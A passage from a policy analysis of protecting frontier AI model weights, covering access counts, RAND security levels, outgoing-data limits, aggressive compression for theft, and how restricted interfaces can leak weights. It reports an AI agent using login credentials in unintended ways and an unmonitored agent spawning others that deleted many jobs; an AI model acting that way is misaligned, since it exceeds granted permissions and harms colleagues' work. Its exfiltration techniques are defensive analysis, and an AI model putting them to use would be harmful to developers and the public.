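| Thiergart and colleagues, draft SL5 standard | "Systems requiring direct weight access" include interpretability | Her system does; her own level depends on a separate document |
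| Anthropic, 2025 insider definition | Persistent or requestable access to "systems that process model weights" | Yes on the natural reading, which puts her outside ASL-3's protection; no if it means authorised access to the weights |
| Anthropic, 2025 two-party control | "any employee needing access to model weights" | Silent |
| Anthropic, 2026 plan for current protections | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Silent; the 2025 exclusion probably carries over |
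| Anthropic, 2026 industry recommendation | "insiders with maximal levels of access" | Yes, but only at a high capability threshold and without a unilateral commitment |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Several people approve access to storage that holds weights | Silent |
| Developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | "unauthorized access to LLM training environments, code, and parameters" | Silent |
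| *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* | Employees or contractors with "privileged access" | Silent |

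## How many researchers need this access, and what would removing it cost?

A developer will count more people if it includes everyone whose code runs alongside the weights, not just those with permission to read the weight files. It can lower that number only by stopping some of them from running their own code there. How much this would disrupt research depends on their work. Some need to run new code on the real weights every hour, while others run jobs there mainly because the cluster makes it convenient.

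### What five kinds of work require

Pre-training code needs full access to the weights, but fewer people need that access than you might expect for such a large project. Most of the research happens beforehand on small models, whose weights would be worth little to a thief. Teams may change the code for these models several times a day. Once the full run begins, they have good reason to leave the code alone, because a mistake can waste weeks of work on tens of thousands of accelerators. Only the people who keep the run going still need access. If the model's error suddenly rises, or a machine starts returning wrong numbers, they have to inspect the weights and gradients, fix the code and restart from an earlier checkpoint, often at short notice.

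In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers constantly add tasks and fix graders that the model has learned to exploit. They don't need the weights for either job, since a grader works only from the model's output. Researchers who change the learning rule need code that accesses the weights, though RAND thinks a fixed interface could support fine-tuning of this kind too.

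Evaluators could give up weight access more easily than other researchers. They write new tests all the time, but most tests need only the model's answers. An important exception is testing what a thief could do with a stolen model. Evaluators train the model to stop refusing, then measure what it will help with. This training changes the weights, but a service could do it for them by running a fixed program on training examples they submit.

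An interpretability researcher may rewrite her code several times an hour, because she often chooses her next measurement based on the last one. She sometimes needs the weights as well as the model's internal values, for instance to trace how one layer's output feeds into another. Requiring two colleagues to approve every code change would suit a long training run but would nearly halt her work. An output limit would let her write code freely but could restrict the large sets of internal values she saves.

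Performance engineers make the model run faster or on fewer accelerators. They write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip, and may revise one dozens of times while tuning it. They can do much of this with random numbers in place of the weights, because multiplying two arrays of a given size takes about the same time whatever they contain. But an engineer who stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 needs the real weights to check that the model's answers are still good. Speed tests on random weights can also mislead, because many large models send each token through only some of their parts, and training determines which parts are busiest. A fixed test program could run many of the checks that need the real model.

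Interpretability researchers and the engineers on call for large training runs would find it hardest to work without writing their own code to run on the loaded model. No developer is known to have published how many people it has in each role or how often their code changes, so any estimate of the group's size is a guess.

### RAND's limits and the disagreement behind them

At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run arbitrary code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. It sets lower limits for the kinds of access that make theft easier, and reserves the more flexible kinds for people with a concrete need. If no one belonged to two groups, up to 170 people would have access. RAND gives no calculation for these figures, and its description of the output-limited arrangement uses 50 accounts, rather than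 100, as an example limit, so the figures are best read as rough guides.

The limits are also the same for developers of every size. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in late 2023, when VentureBeat interviewed its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, so a limit of 100 people would have been a third of its staff. At a company with several thousand employees, that limit could exclude most of the researchers.

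RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access. Some strongly asserted that the weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said that such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts who call it unnecessary presumably think that other controls can protect the weights just as well. Those who call it infeasible may accept that it would improve security but doubt that so few people could build a frontier model. Those who call it unjustified think the extra security is not worth what the developer would give up. RAND does not report how many experts held each view, or whether those who worked at AI companies differed from the rest.

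The disagreement may come partly from different estimates of how trustworthy employees are. If the earlier calculation of leak risk uses a 0.1 percent chance per person, the chance of a leak is about 9.5 percent with 100 people and 2 percent with 20. If it uses 0.01 percent, the figures are 1 percent and 0.2 percent. Cutting the group from 100 to 20 removes about four fifths of the risk in both cases, but that reduction is worth far more in the first. Nobody has good data on which estimate is closer. The calculation also assumes that all 100 people could take the weights, which RAND's output limit is meant to prevent. RAND thinks more restricted interfaces could greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

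No frontier developer is known to have published a count of how many people have access. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a second employee's approval for access requests, but gives no headcount. It again excludes insiders with persistent access to the systems that process weights, this time because defending against them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". According to VentureBeat, Meta committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it, which could be a group of any size. The closest public figure is still Nevo's remark, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, that hundreds of people had access even at the most careful companies.

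Anthropic's Risk Report estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are at any time investigating its deployed models in ways roughly aimed at finding serious misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour the company did not intend. Many of them may only need to query the models, but a company-wide limit in the low tens could still be smaller than this one group.

### Evidence from past thefts and leaks

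The first reason to keep the group small is that spies can recruit even loyal employees. RAND points out that a spy can pose as somebody else and choose a story that suits the target, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from someone who claims to want to slow it down. A recruiter can also talk her into copying one file that seems harmless, then threaten to report her unless she continues. Each additional person with access gives recruiters another possible target.

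RAND's examples show that such recruitment succeeds against organisations that take secrecy seriously. Ana Montes spied for Cuba within the American intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. In 2023, the authorities arrested two US Navy sailors for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes. But limiting access to a smaller group would not necessarily have kept these people out. RAND also describes states that train people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. One of its examples is Marcus Klingberg, who passed weapons research to the Soviet Union while he was deputy head of an Israeli biological institute. Someone that senior would probably have kept his access even if the number of people with it had been cut from 100 to 20.

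Attackers can also use honest employees. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish describes how the hacking group Lapsus$ got into the chip company Nvidia by deceiving people, then moved through the network and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. Limiting weight access to a short list of people would help against this kind of attack only if a thief could not get from an ordinary employee's account to one on the list.

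The two known leaks of leading AI models are Meta's Llama in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights outside the company, so restricting its own researchers' access would probably not have prevented the leak. The leaks are therefore weak evidence about how many researchers should run jobs. They are better evidence for counting the outside organisations that hold copies, which a count of employees leaves out.

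In a more recent incident, which Anthropic learned of in April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send queries to a model. These contractors would not appear on any list of people with weight access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. That model was exposed for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights. A key that could launch arbitrary jobs on the cluster would have been much more dangerous. The incident therefore supports limiting people to queries wherever their work allows it, but it doesn't help decide whether 20 or 100 people should have access.

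None of these cases lets us compare a small group with a large one at otherwise similar companies, and thefts that nobody detected are missing from the record. The best practical argument for a small group may be that a company can watch it more closely. At SL3, RAND wants extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. It also cites a US Department of Defense report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. A security team can follow up such concerns properly for 20 people but would struggle with several hundred.

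### The cost to research

Slower debugging can be expensive in a large training run. Suppose a fault stops a run on 50,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, so every idle hour costs $100,000. If the only engineer allowed to inspect the weights is asleep and takes three hours to respond, the delay costs $300,000. These prices are invented, but a run that lasts for months will have many faults. This is a good reason to give access to enough engineers that one is always on duty, which is still far fewer than the whole development team.

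A smaller group also means fewer independent checks. If only two people can examine the inside of a model, nobody else can repeat their measurements and catch any mistakes. Restricting access could reduce checks by outsiders too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes a recent commitment to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. If these evaluators needed to run their own code on the weights, they would compete with employees for a limited number of places in the group.

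Safety researchers might lose access first, because a developer cannot produce a model without the people who train it but can release one that nobody has studied with interpretability tools. A manager with 20 places to fill and a release date to meet will be tempted to give the places to the training team. This is a prediction, and no developer is known to have cut safety researchers' access for this reason. A developer could prevent it by reserving places for them. Safety researchers would also have a problem with their tools, because the popular interpretability software that RAND describes gives full weight access, which would break RAND's SL3 rules.

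Most estimates of these costs are opinions. RAND's experts expected some SL4 and SL5 security measures to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, but they differed widely over those measures, and RAND did not quantify the harm. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He said the estimate was not well calibrated, and it covers the whole security programme, so it does not show what removing weight access alone would cost. Elhage and colleagues, who built and used a tool that runs code beside the model, said some searches would be orders of magnitude slower without that arrangement. Their experience makes this better evidence, but it applies to one kind of search, and a researcher who lost access might find another way to answer the same question.

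According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company proposed in February 2026 to build a small "mock secure research environment" that would simulate its main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks, and to measure the effect on productivity. By May, early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, it announced that it had built prototype environments and spent most of its effort running workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost, but it gave no figures. Even if Anthropic publishes them, they will measure how isolation affects people who still have access, and the effect of removing people's access could be quite different.

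In the same update, Anthropic said it planned to put inference systems in isolated environments soon. Inference is a sensible place to start because it can run on fixed code and return only text. Isolating it successfully would not show that interpretability researchers could work under the same conditions.

Developers might be able to postpone some of the loss to research. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to enable American AI companies to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Researchers could then keep their present access until a model became dangerous enough to justify the restrictions. But the company would have to predict that moment several months in advance. It would also need replacements for its researchers' tools by then, and it can only find out whether those work by using them.

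### AI agents with a researcher's permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a command line. When a researcher asks one to run an experiment, it can write the code and submit the job under her account, so the cluster records the job as hers. A developer that counts people will count her once, whether she works alone or directs 50 agents.

Agents already write most of the code at one frontier developer, Anthropic, which discusses the trend in *When AI builds itself* (2026). News headlines put the share at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, 2026) and over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, 2026). Neither figure measures how many agent-written jobs run beside the weights, but both suggest that a researcher may have written little of the program she launches.

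The Next Web also describes a demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing ideas and running their own experiments. Over a combined 800 hours, and for about $18,000 in computing, they closed 97 percent of the performance gap they were given. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. This shows that a couple of people could direct far more experiments than they could write themselves, or even read, but not that the agents could read a frontier model's weights.

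Vetting a researcher is useful partly because she is responsible for what her jobs do, so it is less useful if she doesn't check the code. Anthropic's February Risk Report says that most users automatically approved an agent's code changes and simple commands, such as running tests. A person usually reviewed other commands, but the company thought this review was weak because users almost never saw anything malicious and had stopped being careful. For more than 90 percent of employees, an automated monitor checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. Neither the monitor nor the staff found any action in real use that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was looking for. But the report says that Claude Opus 4.6 had very rarely used login credentials in ways the user did not intend. An agent that did this could use permissions the researcher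 never meant to give it.

In a later incident, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report of that name, an employee ran an unmonitored agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, and one of them deleted many jobs. The harm described was to other people's work and did not involve stolen weights, but the agent had considerable permissions on the kind of system that an access count is supposed to cover. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

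Counting each agent as another person would not solve the problem, because the earlier calculation of leak risk assumed that each person decides independently, and many agents are copies of the same model. A hidden instruction in a document that misleads one agent is likely to mislead others, so 50 agents may all fail at once. A company also can't run background checks on agents.

A more informative count would separate the people who can launch code beside the weights from the agent accounts that can. Each agent would then need its own identity, preferably with fewer permissions than the researcher who uses it. The *Security Architecture* section of the draft SL5 standard goes further and keeps experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves that hold the weights. A developer could instead require a person to review each agent-written job before it runs in an enclave. But The Decoder reports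 that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so this rule would slow research further as agents wrote more of the experiments.

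## Can a limit on outgoing data replace a limit on people?

Instead of removing researchers or reviewing every job that they and their agents launch, a developer could limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Researchers could still run any code on those machines and read every number in the weights, but the connection to the rest of the company would be so slow that sending out a full copy would take years.

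For a very large model, an output limit of this kind can provide much of the protection that a shorter access list would. How much it provides depends on how far a thief could shrink the model before sending it and how much data honest researchers need to send, and experts disagree about both.

### The basic calculation

The time a thief needs is

time to take a copy = effective model size ÷ permitted output rate.

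The effective model size is the smallest amount of data from which somebody could rebuild a useful copy of the model. Suppose for now that this is the example model's full 1 TB. At 10 GB a year, sending out that much data would take 100 years.

The 100 years is a minimum because it assumes that the thief gets the whole allowance. Legitimate work would use some of it, and colleagues would probably complain if their results stopped arriving. The calculation also assumes that the limit covers every connection out of the machines. A second connection with its own 10 GB a year would halve the time.

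Only outgoing data needs a limit. In RAND's example, the server that holds the weights has a one-way channel for uploading code and data, and a second, slow channel for results. A researcher can therefore send in a new program or a huge set of test questions without delay.

If all the researchers share one allowance for outgoing data, the time needed to copy out the weights doesn't depend on how many researchers there are. At 10 GB a year, a copy takes 100 years whether ten people run jobs or 500. But having more people makes it more likely that somebody will try to take the weights or find a way around the limit, and RAND caps the number of people even where it limits their output.

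### RAND's figures for SL3

One of RAND's options at SL3 lets approved researchers run arbitrary code on the weights as long as their total output stays low, for example below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the 1 TB model, this is 10 GB a year. RAND gives two examples of how a developer might set the limit, with very different results.

In the first, a server can send out at most 400 KB an hour. That is 3.5 GB a year, about a third of 1 percent of the model, so a full copy would take 285 years. A single server stays well within the 1 percent, but three together would slightly exceed it.

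In the second, each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month to use as she wishes, and the developer strictly caps the number of accounts at, for example, 50. One account can then take out 12 GB a year, more than the 1 percent that RAND suggested for all users combined. Fifty accounts can take out 600 GB a year, and the whole model in 20 months.

RAND defends the quota by arguing that researchers who used all of it for theft would still take too long for the theft to be feasible or useful. That is true of one dishonest researcher, who would need 83 years, but it is much less convincing for an intruder who has taken over the system that manages the accounts. To keep 50 accounts within 1 percent, the developer would have to cut each account's quota to about 17 MB a month. Somebody could also use a full month's quota in one afternoon, so the security team may get far less warning than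 the yearly average suggests. An hourly limit on the connection avoids this.

RAND also writes that individual researchers cannot read more than "about 100 bits per second", but the hourly limit of 400 KB is about 890 bits a second. RAND may have been describing how fast a person reads, or it may have confused bits with bytes, since 400 KB an hour is 111 bytes a second. The difference matters for any policy that uses the number, because a limit of 100 bits a second would lengthen the 285 years to more than 2,500.

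### Caps built into hardware

At SL4, RAND wants the hardware itself to enforce the limit, for instance through cables that cannot carry more data. The total sent over all connections each year must stay below a certain share of the weights' size. RAND suggests 5 percent but calls for more research on the right figure. For the 1 TB model, this is 50 GB a year, or about 12.7 kilobits a second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

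The 5 percent cap at SL4 is higher than the 1 percent limit at SL3, but it applies to every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside, including any that carry answers to customers. The SL3 limit applies only to researchers who run arbitrary code under that option.

The hardware is important because an attacker who takes control of a software limit can raise it, while a narrow cable stays narrow even if the attacker controls every computer attached to it. Thiergart and colleagues follow the same reasoning in their draft SL5 standard, which requires a hardware cap at the boundary of each weight enclave so that the protection holds even if nobody notices an attempt to steal the weights. They leave each organisation to set its own percentage, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They say the method depends on the model being much larger than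 the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

A busy public service may not satisfy that assumption. The 5 percent cap would allow the example model about 137 MB of output a day, while inference providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. For this reason, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) examine ways to check a server's answers against a trusted copy of the model. These checks can reduce the room for hidden data but cannot eliminate it. A developer might therefore put a tight limit on its research copy, but that limit would not protect the copy that serves customers, which would need other safeguards.

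### How small could a useful copy be?

A thief may not need the full 1 TB. Engineers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and RAND notes that models with 4 bits per weight still perform decently. At 4 bits, the example model's 500 billion weights take up 250 GB. For some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. If the example model is one of them, the thief needs 62.5 GB, a sixteenth of the stored size. RAND expects people to find ways to reduce the size further, and advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the stored size, and preferably smaller still.

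RAND doubts that 1 percent of a model's weights would be of much use to anyone, though it warns that this may change. The 1 percent figure is less reassuring if a useful copy can be much smaller than the stored model. Output equal to 1 percent of the stored size would be a tenth of a copy that is ten times smaller, and all of a copy that is 100 times smaller.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) claims that thieves could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Engineers normally compress a model so that it runs quickly and cheaply, so they can't use methods that badly damage it. A thief can compress it much further, because they can accept a damaged copy and pay for further training to repair it.

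The evidence for 16 times comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than 300 times smaller than the example. Brown and colleagues tested it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The original model scored 56.5 percent. A copy compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, or about 14 times rather than 16, scored 54.9 percent after repair training, a small loss. Random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

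They had much less success with a model of 7 billion parameters. Compressing it to about 1.5 bits per parameter made it less than 11 times smaller, yet its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, losing nearly half of its margin over guessing. Even at 3 bits it lost five points. They used only 50 million tokens of training to repair this model, against a billion for the smaller one, so a thief with more money might recover more, but the experiment does not support the claim of little loss.

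The figure of 100 has the weakest support. Brown and colleagues compressed a published Meta model with 70 billion parameters to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, and found that the restored parameters remained close to the originals. They did not fully test what the model could still do. A working copy of that model in under 1 GB would be remarkable, and the closeness of the parameters is only indirect evidence that the copy would work. They also found signs that larger models compress better, which would make frontier models the easiest to shrink, but that conclusion is extrapolated from models far below frontier size.

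The times below are for the 1 TB model and assume that the thief uses the entire allowance.

| Effective size | 400 KB an hour | 1 percent a year | 5 percent a year | 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (no reduction) | 285 years | 100 years | 20 years | 20 months |
| 250 GB (4 bits per weight) | 71 years | 25 years | 5 years | 5 months |
| 100 GB (10 times smaller) | 29 years | 10 years | 2 years | 2 months |
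| 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 18 years | 6 years | 15 months | 38 days |
| 10 GB (100 times smaller) | 3 years | 1 year | 73 days | 6 days |

A developer that followed RAND's minimum advice would plan for an effective size of 100 GB and could expect a 1 percent limit to hold for ten years. The case in the bottom row may never occur, but a developer cannot yet rule it out, and in that case the SL4 cap would hold for 73 days instead of 20 years.

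Whether 73 days is too short depends on what the delay is for. One purpose is to let the stolen model go out of date, though that does little to prevent misuse. The other is to give the developer time to notice the theft, which Brown and colleagues describe with a simple model. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs *T* days escapes notice with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *T*. They assume a daily chance of 0.1 percent, which gives the thief a 93 percent chance of going undetected for 73 days, 48 percent for two years, and less than 0.1 percent for 20 years. If the daily chance is 1 percent instead, the thief's chance over 73 days falls to 48 percent, so a limit is more useful to a company that watches its traffic closely. Nobody knows the true daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues call highly situational.

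The developer can also choose how long it should take to copy the model out, and calculate the rate limit from that. If it wants this to take three years and assumes that a useful copy could be as small as 10 GB, it can allow 3.3 GB a year, or 380 KB an hour. RAND's hourly example is therefore about right even on the most pessimistic assumption in the table, but its monthly quotas are far too high.

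Smaller models are harder to protect this way. At 400 KB an hour, a thief would need just under six years to copy a 20 GB model, or seven months if they could compress it to a tenth of its size. RAND accepts that limiting the rate may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this increased the difficulty by only 3 to 10 percent.

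### What researchers could still take out

At 400 KB an hour, one person could receive about 67,000 words of text, several times what anyone can read in that time. Fifty people sharing the connection would get about 1,300 words an hour each, which is not much but may be enough for someone whose program mainly sends back scores and error messages.

The researcher with 10,000 chemistry questions would have to change how she works. If each answer runs to 300 words, the full set is 18 MB and takes 45 hours to send out. If her program marks the answers where the model runs and sends out only a single letter for each, the results take a minute and a half. She could then request the full text of the few dozen answers that look strange.

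The limit is a bigger problem for interpretability researchers. In the example model, one internal vector is about 33 KB, so 400 KB an hour is enough for one layer's vectors for about 12 tokens, or roughly nine words of text. If the model has 100 layers, sending the vectors from all of them for a single token takes more than eight hours. One layer's vectors for a million tokens, a modest sample for this kind of research, come to 33 GB. Sending them would take over nine years at 400 KB an hour. Under the SL4 cap, it would use two thirds of a whole data centre's allowance for the year.

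Researchers must therefore analyze the vectors inside the boundary, and some of their work already suits this. A search with Anthropic's tool Garcon, for example, kept only ten short texts, which would pass through the slow connection in under a minute. A researcher who trains a tool on millions of vectors can also leave the vectors and the tool inside and send out only what she learned.

But she also has to look at her data while she decides what to measure next, and looking at it from outside uses the allowance. Brown and colleagues estimate that a compressed image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is about 1.5 MB, which would take almost four hours to arrive, so she couldn't work through an ordinary remote screen. She could send out the few hundred numbers behind a chart and draw it on her own computer, though somebody would have to rebuild her tools to do this automatically. Mistakes could also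 use up much of her quota. A program that accidentally printed one of the model's large square arrays would use more than half of a 1 GB monthly quota. RAND recognises that developers may need new software to keep people from using up their quota without realising it.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposes keeping the weights in an inner data centre and having approved researchers work at computers in an intermediate data centre next to it. One limit would apply to data leaving the inner centre, and another to data leaving the intermediate centre for the outside world. The limit on the inner centre could presumably be looser, because much research data never needs to leave a local network. The researchers would have to travel to the site, or the developer would have to build it where they already work.

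Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the output that needs to leave the enclave. An organisation can put the systems that handle the most data inside the enclave, combine results before they leave, and remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They also suggest that the strongest model, inside the enclave, could write a plan for an experiment that less capable models outside would carry out.

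The slowest task would be sending a checkpoint to another data centre, which would take 20 years under the 5 percent cap, so the SL5 draft requires staff to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft also expresses doubt that training across several sites could continue in its present form. Two sites that train one model have to keep exchanging gradients, and a full set of gradients for the example model is about as large as the weights.

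### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its ASL-3 protections. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. If unusually heavy outgoing traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block it. Anthropic described most of its other measures as established good practice, but called this one more specific to weights. In a longer report that month, it described the controls as experimental.

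In this form the controls seem to have worked partly as an alarm. An alarm for unusual traffic can catch someone who copies the weights quickly, but only a low, hard cap slows down a thief who keeps traffic at normal levels. Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough over time that taking the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. Evidently they were not that low in May 2025. The company thought it might eventually have to move weights to isolated networks, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

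To limit outgoing data, the company first had to find out how data left its systems, and it said this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work. Exceptions are especially damaging to an output limit because a single fast connection that escapes the limit can carry the whole model out in hours.

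Anthropic's two texts from May 2025 don't give the permitted rate, so nobody outside the company could work out how long copying the weights would take. Its February 2026 Risk Report still listed the limits but excluded insiders with persistent access, so Anthropic was not then claiming that the limits would stop a researcher who runs her own code beside the weights. To show that they now do, Anthropic would have to state the permitted rate, the connections the limits cover and the effective size it assumes for the weights.

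### Why experts disagree about output limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting output. Some thought such limits were incredibly useful and believed a developer could introduce them without seriously restricting legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming legitimate use. RAND does not say how many experts held each view or what evidence they gave.

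The two sides may have been picturing different systems. In a research cluster with a very large model, where the analysis runs on the same machines that hold the weights, a tight limit on outgoing data delays theft of the weights by years and hinders the research only tolerably. A public service sends out far more data, and a limit low enough to protect the weights could stop it from answering its customers.

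Greenblatt is more hopeful than this about public services. He argues that the total number of tokens a developer's best model generates over its lifetime may be similar to its number of parameters, because a developer with much heavier demand would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. Also, most of the text a model handles is input, which doesn't have to leave the data centre. He then proposes compressing the answers with a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. Copies of it would run inside and outside the boundary and predict what the strong model will write, so the data centre would need to send only corrections where the prediction fails. Greenblatt thinks this might reduce output by 100 times, to 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, if the example model generated 500 billion tokens in its lifetime, its compressed output would total about 6 GB.

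That would be small next to a 1 TB model but not next to a 10 GB stolen copy of it, so compression can help the thief as much as the developer. Much also depends on whether developers still use their strongest models comparatively lightly, which only they know. Greenblatt says that he is not a security expert and is very unsure of the numbers. He gives a 25 percent chance that the scheme could cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security to take the weights, and a 60 percent chance that limiting and compressing output would be a useful defence even without that guarantee.

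The sceptics have a better argument that a limit would be ineffective than they had in 2024, because experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that a tenfold discount may not be cautious enough. But they would still need to show that a heavily compressed frontier model works. The vector example shows that a limit would make the present way of working impossible for some researchers. It doesn't show that they would learn less with good tools inside the boundary, and no frontier developer is known to have published a measurement of that.

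### What an output limit does not stop

Small secrets pass through such a limit easily. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, which takes less than a third of a second to send at 400 KB an hour. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that even far slower leaks, which may take too long to carry a whole model, can still carry a secret. If the developer keeps an encrypted backup of the weights somewhere less secure, a thief may need only the key from the secure system. Training methods and other research ideas are also small enough to get out.

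A dishonest researcher could also misuse the model without taking the weights. If she can run any code on the machines that hold them, she can switch off the safeguards around the model, train away its refusals and ask it for help with something dangerous. The answer might be only a few pages long, so an output limit would do almost nothing to prevent this. Greenblatt considers such unmonitored use probably much less bad than the loss of the weights, since the developer can end it once somebody notices. An output limit also leaves open how much outsiders can learn about a model from the answers it is allowed to give.

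An output limit protects only the copies of the weights behind it. A checkpoint in an older storage system, or a copy at a partner company, may have a fast connection without such a limit, and a thief will prefer to steal that copy. The limit therefore depends on an accurate list of every place where the weights are stored.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. The SL5 draft could make drives more common, since staff would use them for every transfer above the limit. Greenblatt proposes searching people as they leave and having them work in groups that watch each other, and RAND bans personal devices near the protected machines at SL4. A developer with a good output limit could let more researchers run code remotely, but could still give only a few people physical access to the machines.

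## Can researchers work through interfaces that do not show the weights?

An output limit lets a researcher run any code on the machines that hold the weights but restricts what she can send out. A developer could instead keep her code off those machines and return her results at normal speed by putting the weights behind a restricted interface, a service that performs a fixed set of operations on the model. She sends a request and the service runs it and returns the result, so her own code never has access to the weights.

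Companies already sell fine-tuning through interfaces that do not show the weights, and researchers could run most evaluations this way too. Interpretability research is much harder to support through such an interface, because the internal vectors it studies can reveal far more about the weights than text can.

### The operations RAND would allow

A developer can meet RAND's SL3 rule against direct read access by having its security team review every operation on the weights and certify that each one would be difficult to abuse to extract all the weights. For inference, RAND suggests a service that accepts only text and returns only the model's output tokens or its scores for possible next tokens. This service would be enough for the researcher with 10,000 chemistry questions.

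Fine-tuning requires more than this, and RAND proposes two services for it, open only to trusted researchers. The forward service takes the vectors that represent the input tokens, runs them through the model and returns the results from the last layer. The researcher calculates the error in those results on her own machine, along with how a small change in each number would affect it. She sends these gradients to the backward service, which works back through the layers and returns the gradients for the input vectors. Both services use all the weights, but she sees only the inputs and outputs.

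Neither service, as RAND describes it, changes the model. She could use them to train something attached to the model, such as a set of input vectors that steers it towards a task. To change the model itself, she would need another operation that applies the update inside the service.

### Why hiding the weights is not enough

RAND warns that code can be easy to abuse even if it never copies the weights directly. One of its examples is a function that takes a position in the list of weights and returns the weight at that position. One weight out of 500 billion is useless to a thief, but a researcher can write a program that calls the function for every position and collects them all.

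RAND's other example is a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the loss. A loss function is a formula that scores how wrong the model's output is, and researchers often want to write their own. But if the formula can refer to the weights, the user can define the "loss" as the value of one weight, and the function will return that weight, just as the one that looks up weights by position does.

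An interface can also give away weights that the user has no way to refer to. Consider a very small linear layer, with three inputs and one output:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The service keeps the three weights secret, but it accepts any three inputs and returns the output. Suppose the weights are 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0. The inputs (1, 0, 0) give an output of 0.5, which is the first weight. The inputs (0, 1, 0) give −1.2, and (0, 0, 1) give 2.0, so three queries reveal all three weights.

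Banning these inputs would not help. The inputs (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) would still give −0.7, 2.5 and 0.8, forming three equations in three unknowns with only one solution. Any three queries work as long as none is a combination of the other two.

Making a linear layer large does not protect its weights either. The example model's square arrays have 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs. Each query returns 16,384 numbers, so 16,384 queries are enough to find all 268 million weights in one array.

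The weights of a complete language model are much harder to recover, and the method that solves the toy example would not work. The model applies nonlinear steps between its linear layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and each number it outputs depends on billions of weights at once. The toy example matters most for interfaces that show the inside of a model, where a researcher may be able to observe one linear layer on its own.

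At SL4, RAND suggests making small random changes to outputs, for instance by adding noise to the probabilities. This would make each answer in the toy example slightly wrong. But if the noise is fresh each time, averaging 100 answers to the same query cuts the error to about a tenth. Noise therefore mainly raises the number of queries a thief needs. RAND considers such measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

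### How much an interface could leak

Whatever trick a researcher finds, she cannot learn more about the weights than the total amount of data she receives. This gives a minimum:

number of answers needed ≥ effective model size ÷ size of one answer.

If each answer is one internal vector of about 33 KB, the minimum for the full 1 TB model is about 30 million answers. The table compares this with other kinds of answer, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

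| What comes back for each token | Size | Tokens needed before the output equals 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
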